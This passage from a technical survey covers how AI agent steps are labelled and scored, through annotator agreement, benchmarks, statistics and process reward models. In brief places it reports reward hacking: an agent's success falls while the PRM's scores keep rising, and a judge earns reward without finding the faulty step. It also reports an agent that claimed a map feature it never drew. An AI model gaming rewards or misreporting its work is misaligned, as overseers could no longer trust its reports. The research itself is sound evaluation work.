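The parsers were equally good by the human standard, but each beat the other by several points when the standard was made by correcting its own output. Each also gained two or three points when the standard was made by correcting the other's output, because the two had some tendencies in common. Similarly, suggestions from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 might raise the scores of those two judges most and those of other language models a little. The effect is probably smaller in AgentProcessBench, where annotators consulted three sets of suggestions instead of editing one. Scoring all 20 judges against the unaided group's labels would show whether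 the scores of the two suggesting models fall relative to the others.

### Annotrace and the order of work

Annotrace, the labelling tool from Huang and colleagues, also has built-in model suggestions. It reads six formats of recorded agent runs and turns each run into an ordered list of steps, nested where one agent delegates to another. The user writes the questions and possible answers, and can limit a question to some kinds of step or make it depend on an earlier answer. For example, "what went wrong?" appears only after someone has called an error critical.

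A language model can read ten sampled runs and propose up to three questions, which the user can edit or reject. It can then answer the questions for each run before the person does. The software records whether a person or a model gave each answer, and the model's suggestions never overwrite human decisions.

That safeguard protects answers people have already given, but it doesn't prevent anchoring when they see the model's suggestions first. A team could have people label a sample of runs before they see any suggestions. Annotrace can then compare the two sets of labels question by question. It calculates raw agreement and Cohen's kappa and lists the disputed steps. The list is often the most useful part, because a cluster of similar disputes usually points to a missing rule.

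Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82, but these figures come from two models rather than two people. They cover only 22 answers about six runs, so the models must have disagreed on two. Even if we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement is about 72% to 97%. The tool also reproduced all 235 units that an earlier team had marked out by hand in 40 runs, which is better evidence for it and means old labels can carry over.

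### Agreeing on a single step

People agree much less when they have to pick one step to blame. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. For each run, annotators named the agent responsible and the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. The 22 annotators, master's and doctoral students in computer science, typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. A model summarised the activity in each log to help them navigate it, but did not suggest a cause.

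In the main round, 294 runs had more than one annotator, which gives 310 pairs to compare:

| What the two annotators had in common | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same responsible agent | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

The 40.3% agreement is not directly comparable with AgentProcessBench's 89.1% because chance agreement differs between the two tasks. AgentProcessBench annotators choose among three labels and would agree 53% of the time by chance. With about 150 steps to choose from, chance agreement is perhaps 1%. Correcting for chance turns the 40.3% into a kappa of about 0.4, which is still well below AgentProcessBench's 0.767, though the gap is smaller than between the raw percentages.

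High agreement is also easier to reach on step labels than on root causes, because most steps in an ordinary run are plainly fine and annotators get credit for agreeing on each of them. If two people agree about 149 steps of a 150-step run but differ over whether step 20 was a mistake, their step labels match on over 99% of the run, yet they may name root causes a hundred steps apart. Even at AgentProcessBench's 89.1% agreement, two annotators would label every step of a nine-step run identically only about 35% of the time if their disagreements fell at random (0.891⁹ ≈ 0.35). Disagreements cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

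Identifying a root cause also takes more judgement. The annotator has to decide which errors mattered to the failure, whether anyone repaired them, and whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it from another agent's instruction. When two annotators named the same agent, they chose the same step 59.0% of the time. When they named different agents, they chose the same step 3.8% of the time, and their choices were a median of 42 steps apart. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what went wrong rather than exactly where to mark it.

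Some disagreements are only about which step to mark. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the prices of five places to stay and treated each nightly rate as the total for two nights. It did so in a single output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77. The official root cause is step 73, although the property that put the trip over budget appears in step 74. An annotator who chose step 74 would have found the same misunderstanding. But such near misses are a minority, since only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed were within five steps of each other.

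Agreement was even lower in an earlier calibration round on 100 runs, where pairs of annotators chose the same step 24.7% of the time. The team then refined how annotators searched the logs and recorded evidence, but kept the same definition of a root cause. These changes may explain the improvement, although the two rounds used different runs.

The team's own method, RCTA, retrieves suspicious steps from the log and then checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the official root cause in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the best of five other methods. On the runs with several annotators, it matched a randomly chosen annotator 23.5% of the time on average. A second person did so 40.3% of the time, which is a more realistic target for automated methods than 100%.

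### Discarding disputed cases

Some benchmarks drop the cases that annotators can't agree on. For *ProcessBench* (2024), three annotators looked for the earliest error in each mathematical solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators, until three had given the same answer. The team discarded solutions that never reached three matching answers, and the whole process removed about 30% of solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, discarded about 15% in a similar way, after letting annotators read each other's reasons and reconsider.

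Discarding the solutions that annotators disagree on makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark easier than the work it is meant to represent. In ProcessBench, the harder problems needed more annotators, so the discarded solutions were probably harder than average too. Suppose a judge finds the first error in 80% of the clear solutions but only 50% of the disputed ones. If 30% of all solutions are disputed, the judge's accuracy across all of them is 71%, but its benchmark score would be 80%.

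Dropping cases also changes which kinds of difficult cases remain. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), five people labeled each item after a pilot round to fix unclear rules. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, and the remaining disputes were concentrated in specific boundary cases. For agents, a boundary case might be a third attempt at a failing search, which one annotator calls exploration and another calls waste. A benchmark without such steps would be a weak test of whether a judge can tell 0 from −1. Counting only the errors that all three annotators marked, as Qi and colleagues did in their failed runs, has a similar effect.

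AgentProcessBench keeps its disputed steps and settles them by discussion. This avoids the selection problem, but a judge's mistake on a close call then counts as much as an obvious misreading. The more confident annotator may also have won some of the arguments. Publishing both original labels beside the settled one would let readers score judges separately on the undisputed steps.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed and mostly left disagreements to two experts. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotator. Given the 40.3% agreement elsewhere, a second annotator might well have chosen a different step in more than half of those 747 runs. A final quality check covered every run, but a reviewer who starts from an existing answer is open to anchoring too.

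The team tested how much the choice of annotator affects its rankings. For each of the 294 runs with several annotators, it picked one annotator's root-cause step at random, then rescored all six methods against those steps. It repeated this 10,000 times, and RCTA came first every time. The order of all six methods stayed the same in 98% of repetitions when only exact matches counted as correct, but in only 72% when an answer within five steps also counted. Disagreement between annotators seems to leave a large lead intact, but it can change the order of methods with similar scores.

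### Error bars when steps depend on each other

Error bars for AgentProcessBench will be too narrow if they treat its 8,509 labelled steps as independent. Steps in the same trajectory are related, so a judge that misses the misread surcharge in the rebooking run will probably get steps 4, 5 and 6 all wrong. Trajectories depend on each other too, because five models attempted each of the 200 tasks, and a confusing task can cause a judge to make mistakes on all five attempts.

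A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model evaluation, gives a rough idea of how much too narrow. When observations come in groups with an average size of n̄, the variance of the overall average grows by the factor

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take the 84.06% from the anchoring check. The 100 trajectories should contain about 850 steps, or 8.5 each. If the steps were independent, the margin of error would be about ±2.5 percentage points. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance would grow by a factor of 3.25 and the margin to about ±4.4 points. The five-point gap would then be only just distinguishable from chance.

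Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the error from the data, without assuming a value for ρ. Let s_{i,c} be 1 if a judge labels step i of task c correctly and 0 if not, let s̄ be the average over all n steps, and treat each task as a group. In slightly simplified form, the standard error is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_{i,c} − s̄) ]² ).

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one task before squaring them. These deviations largely cancel out if a judge's mistakes are scattered, but if the mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks, those tasks add large squares and the standard error grows. On real evaluations with grouped questions, Miller found standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large as the naive ones.

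Resampling by task gives the same kind of error bar and also works for measures with no simple formula, such as kappa:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from each of the four sources, putting each task back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every task drawn, include all five trajectories with all their steps.
3. Calculate the measure on this new collection.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

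To compare two judges, we score both on each collection and record the difference. Judges tend to do worse on the same tasks, so the difference usually varies less than either score. If the original labels are available, we can also account for disagreement between annotators by drawing one annotator's labels at random for each trajectory.

Such intervals can be wider than expected. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), which tests models that interpret images, reports a kappa of 0.72 from 120 examples labelled by two people, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.84. AgentProcessBench's kappa of 0.767 comes from far more steps, but the width of its interval also depends on the number of tasks, which is 200.

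Results for a single source need more care because each source has only 50 tasks. According to the statistical work that *GYROval* draws on, that is about the minimum number of groups for standard errors of this kind, which tend to be too small with fewer. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the usual intervals failed on small grouped datasets, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave reliable ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a related model that estimates each judge's ability and each group's difficulty together. The model assumes that steps are equally alike within every group, which is doubtful for agents because one early mistake can make most steps of a failed run much more alike than the steps of a successful run.

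## Training a reward model to score agent steps

AgentProcessBench has 8,509 labelled steps, which is enough to test a judge. PRM800K, a dataset used to train a reward model to check mathematics, has nearly a hundred times as many. Labelling agent runs by hand on that scale would take an enormous amount of expert time, so most developers train their reward models on signals that are easier to collect. The most common is whether the agent goes on to succeed after a step.

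### Estimating a step's value from rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the result we can expect after taking it:

Q^π(s_t, a_t) = E[r(τ)].

Here s_t is everything the agent has seen before step t, a_t is the step, and r(τ) is the result of a run τ that continues from there under the policy π. If the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the chance of success. The Monte Carlo method estimates it by restoring the run to just after the step, letting the policy finish the task N times, and taking the share of continuations that succeed.

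Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced this way of labelling steps in 2024 with Math-Shepherd, a reward model for mathematics. The method suits mathematics because a solver can restart from any line of a calculation, which takes only computing time. The labels are often cruder than the share of continuations that succeed. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as labelling a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

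Suppose we run eight continuations after each step of the rebooking run, where the agent misreads a $180 surcharge as $80. The success counts are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Local label | Successes out of 8 | Estimated value | Change from previous step | Label if any success counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | +1 | 5 | 0.625 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Searches, but the search times out | 0 | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
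| 3 | Searches again and gets results | +1 | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Misreads the surcharge | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | Asks for consent | +1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Books the change | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 7 | Answers the baggage question | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Reports the wrong charge | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated value falls sharply at step 4, where the agent made its mistake. The all-or-nothing label for that step is still 1, because in one continuation the agent happened to catch the misreading before paying. This label also depends on how many continuations we sample, and sampling more gives more bad steps a label of 1. If the true chance of success after a bad step is 10%, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 57% of the time, and at least one of 32 succeeds 97% of the time.

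The share of successes doesn't have that bias, but it is noisy. With eight continuations, its standard error can be as large as 18 percentage points, so only the fall at step 4 clearly stands out from chance. This short run took 64 continuations, and labelling every step of AgentProcessBench the same way would take about 68,000.

### Where values and human labels part

More sampling would not make these values match human labels, because each value also reflects mistakes in earlier steps. The change in value from one step to the next removes that effect, but it measures only whether a step was better or worse than what the policy usually does. Competent routine steps, such as repeating the failed search in step 3 or answering the baggage question in step 7, therefore score about zero, where a human would give them +1.

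A step's value also depends on the agent's policy. An agent that always rereads the price before payment would recover from the misreading in most continuations, so step 4 would have a high value. The same misreading would be a more serious mistake for an agent that doesn't reread the price.

A step can also get a high value through luck. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a step isn't right just because a right answer can be reached from it. If the customer in the refund run really had booked that morning, nearly every continuation would end in a valid refund, and the agent's promise would have a value close to 1 even though the agent made it without checking.

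Xi and colleagues argue that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness, because an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back. Such a click barely lowers the value, which they see as an advantage and others see as a reason to distrust values. Values work less well for the many agent actions that are hard to undo.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that irreversible actions also obstruct sampling, because the agent cannot return to the earlier state for another attempt. Estimating the value of step 5 in a live booking system could charge the customer up to eight times. A simulated booking system avoids the charges but needs a simulated customer who responds as a real one would. Researchers have therefore mostly developed these methods in games and mock websites that they can reset.

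### Two systems called AgentPRM

Two separate systems from 2025 share the name AgentPRM. The first, from February, is by Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. It never has to restore a half-finished run. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning, and the software groups all the runs that passed through the same history s and then took the same action a. Calling that group G(s, a), the target for the PRM is the group's average result:

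Q̂(s, a) = (1/|G(s, a)|) Σ_{τ∈G(s,a)} R_t(τ),

where R_t(τ) is the reward that run τ earned from that point on, with later rewards discounted. The PRM's prediction Q(s, a) is then trained with a cross-entropy loss,

L = −[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)],

which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. If one of the four runs in a group succeeded, the PRM learns to output about 0.25.

Two runs fall into the same group only if they are identical up to that step. Choudhury collected 10,000 runs per round from a training set of 3,257 games, or about three per game if he spread them evenly. Many later steps must therefore have had only one run in their group, and their target was whether that run succeeded. A single outcome is a noisy target, so the PRM has to smooth out the noise by learning from similar steps in other games.

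The games came from ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to shelf 1". Both the agent and the PRM started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B. At each turn the agent wrote 16 candidate messages, and the PRM picked one. Between rounds, Choudhury also trained the agent on the PRM's scores.

| Rounds of training on PRM scores | Agent alone | Agent with PRM choosing among 16 messages |
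|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| One | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Two | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| Three | 88.1% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o solved 65.7% of the same games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1%, both without training on ALFWorld. The PRM was reliable only for behaviour close to the runs it was trained on. When one agent trained for too long against a fixed PRM, the PRM's scores kept rising while actual success fell from 82% to 70%. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose too.

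The second AgentPRM, which Xi and colleagues released in November, predicts a step's value and also pays attention to how the value changes from one step to the next. They call these promise and progress. Let M_t be the model's prediction for step t and Q̂_t its target. The loss, averaged over steps, is

L = ½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²,

where β sets the weight on progress. Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.5 and 0.6. A model that predicts 0.4 and 0.5 is too low both times but gets the improvement exactly right. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.5 has errors of the same size but mistakes progress for a setback. The first term treats the two models alike, and only the second penalises the wrong direction.

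Comparing consecutive values in this way assumes that the environment is deterministic. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success after it sends a flight search but before the result is known. The search times out, which lowers the chance to 50%, and the agent sensibly tries again. The retry is what the policy would normally do, so its true advantage is zero. But the formula compares the retry's 50% with the earlier 60% and assigns the retry a loss of 0.1 that the timeout caused. Choudhury, by contrast, stresses that agents work in environments whose responses are uncertain.

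Xi and colleagues also need far fewer runs than Monte Carlo labelling. They run each task once and build the targets partly from the PRM's own predictions for later steps, a technique called temporal-difference learning. A parameter λ determines how quickly the influence of later steps fades. With λ set to 0.5 and no discounting, the target for a step two places before the end is the sum of half the PRM's current prediction for that step, a quarter of its prediction for the next step and a quarter of the actual result. Because the targets include the PRM's own predictions, its early mistakes feed back into its training.

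They tested the PRM with beam search, in which the agent keeps several partial runs alive, tries several next actions in each and continues only the highest-scoring ones. With the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, eight partial runs and eight actions for each, the results were as follows:

| Task | Outcome reward model | PRM for promise only | PRM for promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
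| WebShop (buying a product that fits a description) | 57.0% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 83.7% | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| TextCraft (crafting items from recipes) | 43.3% | 44.3% | 56.7% |

Adding progress helps a lot in two tasks and negligibly in the third. The gain also depends on the model, since the half-billion-parameter version gained only five points on WebShop. Beam search needs many copies of the environment, each in a different state, so outside a simulation it has the same problem as rollouts.

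### Wrong actions beside a reference solution

Many agent benchmarks include a correct sequence of actions for each task. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses these sequences to produce pairs of actions, one right and one wrong, without estimating any values. Each example consists of the history so far, the two actions and a description of the available tools. The tasks come from the tool-use benchmarks BFCL, ToolSandbox, GTA and ToolTalk.

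The team collected wrong actions in two ways. In **offline sampling**, the agent sees the reference solution up to a certain step and proposes the next action. If the proposed action differs from the reference action in its tool or main arguments, the two actions form a pair. The proposed action never runs, so even a proposal to delete a file does no harm. But this method only finds mistakes that an agent makes when every earlier step was correct.

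In **online sampling**, the agent carries out the whole task by itself, and the team keeps only the failed runs. A language model compares each failed run with the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected action for it. This method captures more realistic failures, including those that follow from the agent's own earlier choices. But the labels then depend on the language model's ability to find the first error, which is what a judge is supposed to learn.

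A reference solution shows only one way to do a task, so offline sampling can record an equally good alternative as a mistake. To remove pairs mislabeled this way, Li and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku to label whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better. They kept a pair if all three labels were yes and dropped it if all three were no. People checked some of the pairs with mixed labels. In a random sample of 100 pairs that had passed the model filter, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

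This left just under 1,000 pairs. The team used 542 of them, from BFCL and ToolSandbox only, to train three versions of Qwen3-4B, always shuffling the order of the two actions:

- **ToolPRM-Base** learns to name the better action directly. Its loss is −log p(y | h, a₁, a₂, m), where y is the position of the correct action, h the history, a₁ and a₂ the two actions and m the tool description.
- **ToolPRM-CoT** learns to write out its reasoning first, imitating explanations by GPT-5-mini. Its loss is −log p(r, y | h, a₁, a₂, m), where r is the reasoning.
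- **ToolPRM-GRPO** learns by GRPO. It writes eight answers to each example, with reasoning, and gets a reward of 1 for each one that picks the correct action and 0 for the others.

All three compare two actions rather than label each step on its own. They could rank rereading the price above asking for consent, but could not determine whether asking for consent deserves +1, 0 or −1.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
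|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |

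ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average only because of BFCL. On the other three sources it averages 76.0%, while the three commercial models average between 84.0% and 84.8%. It is still a large improvement for a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and it is much cheaper to use than the commercial models.

GTA and ToolTalk supplied no training pairs, so results on them measure how well the training carries over to new sources. ToolPRM-GRPO averaged 79.0% on them, up from 64.9% for the untrained model. The other two versions, trained by imitation, scored below the untrained model, at 56.0% and 51.6%. Reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing did not carry over either. Math-Shepherd, for instance, averaged 50.9% over all four sources, about the same as guessing.

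Li and colleagues also made artificial pairs for the two missing sources by inserting errors into their reference solutions. Such pairs are useful only if the errors resemble the ones agents really make. Training on the pairs raised accuracy on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms, but barely helped on ToolTalk and slightly hurt one version there.

### Why GPT-5 scores below chance on BFCL

GPT-5 chose the right action in only 44.1% of the 111 BFCL test pairs, while guessing between the two actions would average 50%. That figure could be chance, because a guesser would score between 41% and 59% in 95% of attempts. But 13 of the 14 models without ToolPRM training scored below 50% on BFCL, and several scored near 35%, so something about these pairs seems to make the wrong action look better.

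The low score is odd because GPT-5 was one of the three models that checked the pairs. If it had approved them all and then judged them consistently, it would have scored close to 100%. Perhaps many BFCL pairs were disputed and entered the benchmark without its approval. The check may also have been too easy to pass, since the models were told which action was supposed to be better and asked to confirm it. Models often agree with such suggestions, and the test didn't include any.

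One of the team's examples suggests a further explanation. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action calls the copy command with the files' paths. The correct action only changes to another folder, because the copy command in this system works only on files in the current folder. A model that overlooks this restriction will choose the wrong action every time, so pairs like this would push scores below 50%. A model could learn the pattern from the 243 BFCL pairs in the training set. ToolPRM-GRPO's 86.4% would then reflect real knowledge that is specific to BFCL's tools.

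Wrong labels could produce the same scores if the trained model had learned errors that run through both parts of the data. The team's Best-of-8 check is some evidence against this. Agents made eight attempts at each task from GTA and BFCL, and various models chose among them. Models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench improved the agents' success more, and models below 50% often reduced it. BFCL's checker decides whether an attempt succeeded, so the pairs must contain some information about what works. But the correlation doesn't show how many labels are right. Li and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run GPT-5 on each BFCL pair with and without the hint.

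### Training on human labels

Human labels don't depend on a policy or a single reference solution. In a small experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of AgentProcessBench's 1,000 trajectories and tested it on the other 200. The judge reads a whole trajectory and labels every step. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using StepAcc, the share of its labels that match the human ones, as the reward. During training, StepAcc on the test trajectories rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

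A judge that gave every step +1 would score around 63% on AgentProcessBench. Training raised this judge from below that level to roughly 12 points above it, so part of the 19-point gain may come from learning how common each label is.

Under the error-propagation rule, a judge that overlooks the misread surcharge in the rebooking run gets steps 4, 5 and 6 wrong and loses three-eighths of the StepAcc reward, so training strongly rewards finding the first error. A judge that never uses the neutral label loses only one-eighth of the reward in this run, and about one-twentieth over the whole benchmark. Training on StepAcc therefore does little to improve judges on the neutral steps they find hardest.

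The gain may also depend on how Fan and colleagues divided the data, since they don't state whether they kept all five trajectories of a task together in either training or testing. If they split the trajectories at random, fewer than two in a thousand test trajectories would come from a task that was absent from training. The judge could then have learned facts about particular tasks. After training on four attempts at the refund request, for example, it might have memorized that this customer isn't eligible and mark the agent's promise as wrong without checking anything. Li and colleagues prevented this in ToolPRMBench by keeping all examples from the same instruction together. The 74.6% may therefore overstate how well the judge would do on new tasks, which someone could check by repeating the experiment with 160 tasks for training and the other 40 for testing.

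### A score left over from the agent's own training

Most current agents have been through reinforcement learning, which makes useful actions more likely and others less so. Oh and colleagues show that comparing the model before and after this training gives a score for each action without any labels. The method needs two versions of a model, the trained policy π* and the reference model π_ref that it started from. This kind of training usually maximises reward while penalising the policy for moving too far from the reference, with a coefficient β setting the strength of the penalty. For the best possible policy under that objective,

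π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A*(s, a)/β),

where A*(s, a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would normally achieve from state s. Rearranging gives what they call the progress advantage:

A*(s, a) = β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)].

The formula holds even when tools and users respond unpredictably, because the advantage averages over what might happen next. In practice, an action is a single token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a step has two tokens, and training raised the probability of the first from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered that of the second from 0.1 to 0.05. With β set to 1, the tokens score 1.10 and −0.69, and the step's score is their average, 0.20.

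Oh and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. The average success rate with Gemma4-4B was 38.8%, compared with 33.1% for a random choice and 33.6% for the best of three trained reward models. With Qwen3.5-9B it was 62.1%, compared with 54.7% and 54.9%. About three quarters of the gain over a random choice came from WebShop and the airline tasks in τ²-Bench. On BFCL and AgentDojo, a collection of general office tasks, the chosen attempts did no better than a single run in which the model always picked its most likely next token.

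The score can also help predict whether a run succeeded. On the airline tasks, it did better than a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three of four agents, but on the retail tasks Claude did better for three of four, mostly by a wide margin. Oh and colleagues picked the way of combining token scores that worked best for each use, which inflates the results, although they report that a single fixed choice still beat the other methods.

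The derivation assumes that the policy is optimal and that π_ref is the exact model its training started from. Companies seldom release that version, so Oh and colleagues mostly substituted an earlier public one. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so the true reference was known. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, using scores based on the true reference to choose among 128 attempts yielded a successful one for every starting position. Using scores based on the earlier base model was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. Outsiders cannot calculate the score for commercial agents whose developers publish neither version.

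The score also reflects whatever the training rewarded, so it measures progress only as well as those rewards do. If the developers rewarded polite messages as well as correct ones, an agent's polite request for consent to the wrong price could score highly.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes

Fan, Cong and their co-authors use TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision) to train a model that reads a trajectory, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the task succeeded. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if not, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then reinforces everything in the answers with correct predictions, including the reasoning and the step labels. The idea is that checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the result, so rewarding correct predictions also improves the checking.

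They set out when this should work with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information the model's reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model already represents (R) before it starts reasoning. On the right side, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome D is before any reasoning. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate P_e in predicting outcomes. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

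Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the model predicts the outcome wrongly 11% of the time, which subtracts half a bit. If the true step labels would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.3 bits of information about the steps. If they would leave 0.6 bits, the right side of the inequality is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The inequality also applies only to the reasoning, so the labels that the model writes afterwards could still be wrong.

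TIPS works very well in mathematics, where a wrong step usually means a wrong answer. Using 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong, it raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A different Qwen3 model gained 13.9 points when it gave its labels with reasoning, but less than one point without reasoning.

The gains for agents, measured by FirstErrAcc, were much smaller. FirstErrAcc is the share of AgentProcessBench trajectories where a judge finds the same first error as the human annotators.

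| Model | Before TIPS | After TIPS | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 42.5% | 45.0% | +6.0 (τ²-Bench) | +0.8 (HotpotQA and BFCL) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 43.7% | 49.1% | +7.6 (GAIA) | +0.8 (HotpotQA) |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% | +17.2 (GAIA) | −3.2 (HotpotQA) |

Fan, Cong and their co-authors attribute the difference to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent may fail because it left something out or stopped searching too soon, even though no single step was clearly wrong. The rebooking run shows another problem with the reward. A judge can detect that the task failed by comparing the $180 charge with the customer's $100 limit, and so earn the full reward without identifying where the agent misread the price.

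Such shortcuts also occurred in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting whether solutions were right, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. A related model that had already learned to reason step by step improved at both. TIPS therefore seems to strengthen a model's existing habit of checking, and may do little for a model without one.

### Judges that inspect the environment

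A judge that reads only the log can't check anything the log leaves out. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of mistake that this limit causes when agents analyse data by writing and running code.

A process reward model (PRM) can miss silent errors, where code runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. In one example, an agent drew a map of deforestation risk and reported that it had marked a 5.5 km zone around proposed roads. The program saved the image, but the zone wasn't in it. The PRM accepted the step as correct because nothing in the log it was given contradicted the agent's claim.

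The second kind is the reverse, where a judge gives useful exploration a low score. An agent opening an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error message and use it to find the right name. Qiu and colleagues call such failed guesses grounding errors. The PRMs they tested often gave these errors low scores, even in runs that later reached the correct answer.

Because of these weaknesses, general PRMs helped little in choosing between runs. With 16 attempts per task on part of DABStep, a data analysis benchmark, the reward model ThinkPRM raised an agent's accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%. Taking the most common answer, which requires no reward model, did at least as well.

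The team's own model, DataPRM, can run code in the agent's environment before it scores a step. To check the map, it could open the saved image or examine the data behind it. Its reward scheme has three levels, for correct steps, errors the agent can still correct, and errors it cannot recover from. The failed guess at a column name falls in the middle level, so it isn't scored as an unrecoverable error. The neutral label in AgentProcessBench also allows for trial and error.

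Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM, a four-billion-parameter model, on more than 7,000 examples, which they produced by generating varied runs and having each step annotated with the help of expert knowledge. Using DataPRM to choose between attempts improved results by 7.2% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.3% on DABStep. It also did better than a 235-billion-parameter model that scored its own attempts. Qiu and colleagues credit much of this to DataPRM's access to the environment.

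The same idea would help in the refund run, where the log doesn't include the booking date. A judge that could open the reservation would see that the customer had booked three days earlier. The judge would have to look without changing anything, which is simple for a reservation or a copy of a data file but harder for a tool that changes something every time it is called. It would also have to look soon after the step, before later actions or other users change the records.

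Access to the environment can also reintroduce hindsight into the labels. If the judge finds that the customer's claim was true, it might approve the agent's promise even though the agent made it without checking the claim.

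## Measuring how well a judge scores steps

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with human labels for the same steps. They can measure agreement in several ways, and two reasonable metrics may rank the same two judges differently, even on a single run.

### Two judges and one rebooking

AgentProcessBench uses two measures. StepAcc pools the steps of all trajectories:

StepAcc = (steps where the judge's label equals the human label) / (all steps).

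FirstErrAcc gives one point per trajectory. Let j_m be the first step that the human annotators labelled −1 in trajectory m, and ĵ_m the first step that the judge labels −1. Either can be "none". Over M trajectories,

FirstErrAcc = (1/M) Σ_m 1[ĵ_m = j_m],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A judge that reports no error in an error-free trajectory therefore gets the point.

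Suppose two judges label the rebooking run, in which the agent misreads a $180 surcharge as $80. The human labels follow the error-propagation rule.

| Step | What the agent does | Human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Searches, but the search times out | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Searches again and gets results | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | Misreads the surcharge | −1 | +1 | −1 |
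| 5 | Asks for consent to the wrong price | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | Books the change | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Answers the baggage question | +1 | +1 | +1 |
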